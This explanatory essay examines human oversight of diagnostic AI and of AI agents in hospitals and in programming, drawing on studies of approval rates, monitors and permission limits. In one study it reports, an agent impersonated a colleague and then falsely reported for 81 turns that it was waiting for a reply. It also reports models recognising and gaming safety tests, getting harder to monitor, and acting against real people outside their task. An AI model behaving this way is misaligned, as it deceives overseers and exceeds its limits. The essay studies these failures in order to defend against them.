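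Hospitals can be liable for their own failures, such as using software on patients it was not designed for or ignoring reports of faults. Once the AI Act's duties apply in Europe, they will probably influence these cases. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* predicts that, if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the maker's instructions. This makes clear instructions valuable to clinicians, but it also allows a maker to protect itself by telling them to check every output, even if it knows they will not have time.

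The EU has made it easier to sue the maker as well. A new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was negligent. She still has to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but a court can presume either one if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be true. A cancer-detection system is not defective merely because it missed one patient's cancer. Her lawyers would want to know how often that version failed and whether the maker had noticed, which they can find out only if somebody kept records.

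## What changes when the delegate is a general-purpose AI agent?

A hospital might want to delegate both the reading of mammograms and the work that follows a suspicious one. An AI agent could look up the patient's records, find a free appointment, write to her and her doctor, and update the hospital's database. Such an agent is usually a language model (a system trained mainly to produce text) connected to tools that let it run code, open files and send messages.

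Most evidence about supervising agents comes from programmers, who were the first to use them heavily. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's Claude models, and almost half were in software engineering. Medicine and other fields each made up a much smaller share, so what follows applies to hospitals only by analogy.

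### Differences from a diagnostic tool

A radiologist can compare her patients with the 12,433 women in a mammography dataset. A language model learns from trillions of words, far more than anyone could read, and developers usually publish only a broad description of the text. Even with a better description, the hospital would have little to compare, because the developers of a general-purpose agent don't know what its users will ask for, while the developers of screening software know that it will read mammograms.

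A model can therefore score well overall but very poorly on the task that matters. *The Checking Problem* (2026) tested four models on several kinds of office work for regulated firms. Their overall accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 96.9%. On one task, working out whether a financial statement balanced and, if not, by how much it was off, three scored above 90% and the fourth scored 31.9%.

People tend to assume that an agent good at one task will be good at the next. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 participants used the same simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, with its accuracy differing from task to task. Participants who rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Some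 carry-over is reasonable, since a model may be bad at everything, but participants then corrected their estimates only about half as fast as the evidence justified. How much they relied on the AI depended mainly on these estimates.

An agent also takes many actions that depend on one another. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and nobody corrects its mistakes, it will finish a 100-step task without an error only 37% of the time. Mistakes can also stay hidden for a long time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some files. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who checked during those turns would have seen nothing odd.

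In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the first error typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the agents had seen or written something that contradicted the error before the run failed, but they seldom acted on it. An AI model did all the labelling, so the percentages are rough. Because the sample contained only failures, it cannot show how often agents fail.

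An agent can also work faster than people can check its output. If it writes 600 letters an hour and a nurse needs a minute to check each one, she can check only a tenth of them. Greater accuracy may not make up for the extra volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because AI helps people write them. Even if better screening halves its error rate, the agency will approve 50% more harmful applications than before.

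### Auditors and ordinary operators

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight of advanced AI into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. An auditor with the developer's cooperation can still use the training data without reading trillions of words. If a model behaves strangely, she can use software to search the data for examples that might have taught it to do so, then test the model to see whether her explanation holds.

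A hospital normally has no such access. It can give the agent tasks and look at the results, but it will miss any bad behaviour that appears only in situations it did not test. It therefore relies on auditors for knowledge of the agent's training, much as a doctor relies on a regulator's assessment of a drug. The hospital needs to know what the auditors had access to, which version they examined and how long they had. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get far less time to study a model before its release.

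### Supervising an agent that writes code

An operator who cannot learn much about how an agent was trained might hope to compensate by checking its work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this. They asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python to each supervise a coding agent through six short tasks.

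In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed a built-in check, which reported the error to the participant. In the remaining two, it passed the check but contained a defect. The researchers had told all participants that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and make corrections.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there were usable results, or 39%. They rarely missed one through idleness:

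| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the built-in one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without this kind of targeted check.

The largest loss came between the first two rows. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not have revealed the error. A participant had to think of testing a charge with an equal refund, and then notice that the total wasn't zero.

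Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In most of these cases, a manager who asked whether they had checked the work properly would have been told that they had.

Programming skill seemed to help more than experience with agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Participants who often used agents did no better than those who seldom used them. Participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they found the defect as on tasks where they missed it (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but some of that time must have gone into fixing it.

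A visible failure may make people more careful for a short while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task that had failed the built-in check, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This would fit the older findings on complacency, but only six people contributed to the figure of one in 11.

The study probably exaggerates some problems and understates others. A third of the tasks contained a hidden defect, a high rate for a good agent, and some participants said they made less effort because nothing was at stake. One defect was so hard to spot that only 8% of participants fixed it, while 75% fixed the refund error, so a different choice of defects would have changed the overall figure. Real programs are also far longer, so a supervisor has many more places to look. Participants improved with practice, fixing 28% of hidden defects in the first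 round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. They checked about as often in both rounds, but their checks were better targeted in the second.

### Approving and interrupting

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve each command before running it. In Anthropic's usage data, new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between one instruction and the next stop), compared with 5% for new users.

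Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't show that the user caught a mistake. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the data.

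Requiring a person to approve every action is also a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of individual requests. Most requests were presumably harmless, so this rate doesn't show whether users would catch a dangerous one. To test this, the company had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

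The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, but these low stakes don't easily explain the decline within sessions, since they stayed the same throughout. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to switch its customers to an automatic check.

People seem to examine larger decisions more carefully. The same users who refused 3% of individual requests rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work. A plan is easier to judge because it shows what the agent is trying to do, and users see far fewer plans than requests. But users also rejected safe plans that were not what they wanted, so the two figures do not measure the same kind of vigilance.

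In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) objects to approval as a form of oversight on more basic grounds, because someone who understands nothing about an output can still approve or reject it. Lumbroso proposes that agents record, with each important choice, what would have led to a different one. Suppose an agent reports that it kept the newer of two versions of a file. If it adds that the older version refers to a service that no longer exists, the supervisor can check whether that is true. Lumbroso's examples come mainly from personal experience, and nobody has yet shown that such records help supervisors catch more errors.

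### How much human review does an agent need?

People who cannot check everything need to know which cases to check. Decision referral, in which a person takes only the cases the AI is unsure of, can also work for agents if the agents state their confidence in each answer. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan.

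Two of the systems were almost equally accurate by themselves, at 72.8% and 72.5%. For the system and its reviewers together to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases with the slightly more accurate system, but only 29.6% with the other.

The difference arises because some systems are better at signalling which of their answers are wrong. Let *c* be the share of answers that the hospital accepts without review, *a* the share of those that are right, and *b* the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The combined reliability is then

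*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*.

Two hypothetical agents each get 725 of 1,000 cases right. A person reviews the 200 least confident answers from each and gets 180 of them right. The first agent's 200 include 100 of its errors, so 625 of its other 800 answers are right and the combined total is 805. The second agent's 200 include only 60 of its errors, so 585 of its other 800 answers are right and the total is 765.

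The result also depends on the reviewer. If she gets only 70% of the reviewed cases right, the first agent's total falls from 805 to 765. Chatrath and colleagues assumed the reviewers' performance rather than measuring it, although their method can calculate the lowest level that would meet the target. A hospital should measure how well its own reviewers perform, because clinicians have often accepted wrong advice in experiments. It would also want a much higher target, since at 76% nearly a quarter of the answers are still wrong.

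### Using machines to monitor machines

Many developers now have one agent check another's work. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of programmers who use agents, reviewing was the supervisory task they delegated most. Some looked at the code themselves after several rounds of automatic review because, as one put it, "agents and humans catch different types of errors."

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands allows a rough test of that idea. Its automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the check had let through, so adding human approval would have raised the total to just 943 (89.6%). This result applies to commands that were visibly dangerous. A person who knows the project might do better when a command is harmful only because of something the software has no record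 of. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test that concentrated on ambiguous cases, found that the automatic check missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved each action and in 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen their own settings and a model did the grading.

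Automatic monitoring may get harder as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before their release, explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that monitors commonly read both an agent's actions and its written reasoning. AISI found that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. The full report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". A hospital that relies on one model to monitor another would therefore have to retest the monitor whenever it changes either model.

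AISI also found that leading models often consider the possibility that they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never doing this to doing it nearly as often as American models within a few months. In one test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek noted in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

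Good behaviour in tests is one of the main grounds for delegating to an agent, but the operator can infer future behaviour from it only if the agent would act the same way in real use. This isn't a problem for screening software, because a test mammogram looks like any other. But an agent that can often tell tests from real work may behave well in tests because it recognises them. Suppose an agent does nothing harmful in 3,000 tests. By the rule of three, the operator could be 95% confident that it acts harmfully in fewer than 0.1% of cases. If the agent suspected a test in 90% of them, and might act differently when it doesn't suspect one, only the other 300 count, and the limit rises to 1%.

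A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. It might also suspect tests during real work, in which case the test results would be more representative than they seem. The operator cannot tell from clean test results alone whether the agent will behave the same way in real work, so evidence from actual use becomes more important, as do precautions that work however the agent behaves.

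### Can limits replace understanding and watching?

The strongest argument for delegating more to agents is that an operator can limit the damage from a mistake without knowing why it might happen. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that the potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its task. For example, an agent without access to the medication list cannot change a dose, whatever it learned in training.

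Such limits also change how much review is worthwhile. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 5% of cases, each mistake does $10,000 of harm, and a $20 review catches half of the mistakes. Each review prevents $250 of harm on average. If the hospital restricts the agent so that no mistake can do more than $100 of harm, a review prevents at most $2.50 of harm on average, which is less than the $20 it costs.

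*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent used on the author's website that can only propose changes, in a fixed format that software checks. It cannot publish a page or write to the live database. AISI took similar steps after agents in one of its security tests acted against real people outside their assigned task. It paused its riskiest tests and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), tightened the agents' internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its evaluations.

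Restricting an agent makes it less useful. The hospital's agent cannot arrange appointments without access to the calendar, and each new task may require new permissions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls isolating an agent from the rest of a computer safe but "high-maintenance" for this reason. Users who find restrictions tiresome loosen them. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules letting certain commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to cover almost any command.

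Reversible actions need less checking beforehand. A hospital could make more actions reversible by holding the agent's letters for an hour before sending them, or by keeping the old version of every record it edits. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, though a model made that judgement from limited information. At that rate, about eight in every 1,000 actions would be irreversible, and they might be the important ones. If a letter wrongly tells a woman that she is clear of cancer, she may cancel her next appointment before anyone corrects it.

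Undoing a mistake also requires noticing it first, and even then, going back to an earlier state may not be enough. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the first error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Restoring the agent also does not recall messages it has already sent, and a restored agent may repeat a payment.

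Automatic checks have a different weakness. A fixed rule that blocks every message to an outside address is easy to verify, but it cannot distinguish a correct letter from a wrong one. A learned system that reads the letter may be able to, but it needs its own performance record and may miss the same errors as the agent.

Limits can therefore replace much of the monitoring of frequent, low-stakes actions. They help less with harmful actions that the agent had permission to take, such as booking the wrong woman for a biopsy. They also don't entirely remove the need for understanding, because somebody has to know the hospital's systems well enough to decide which permissions are dangerous in combination and which actions can't be undone. A clinician is more likely to know this than the agent's developer.

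The clinician's own checking is then most useful for the agent's plan and the few actions that could seriously harm a patient. She would still need the time, knowledge and authority that any overseer needs, but would face a handful of decisions a day instead of hundreds. Similarly, although Anthropic has made automatic checks the default, it still advises programmers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
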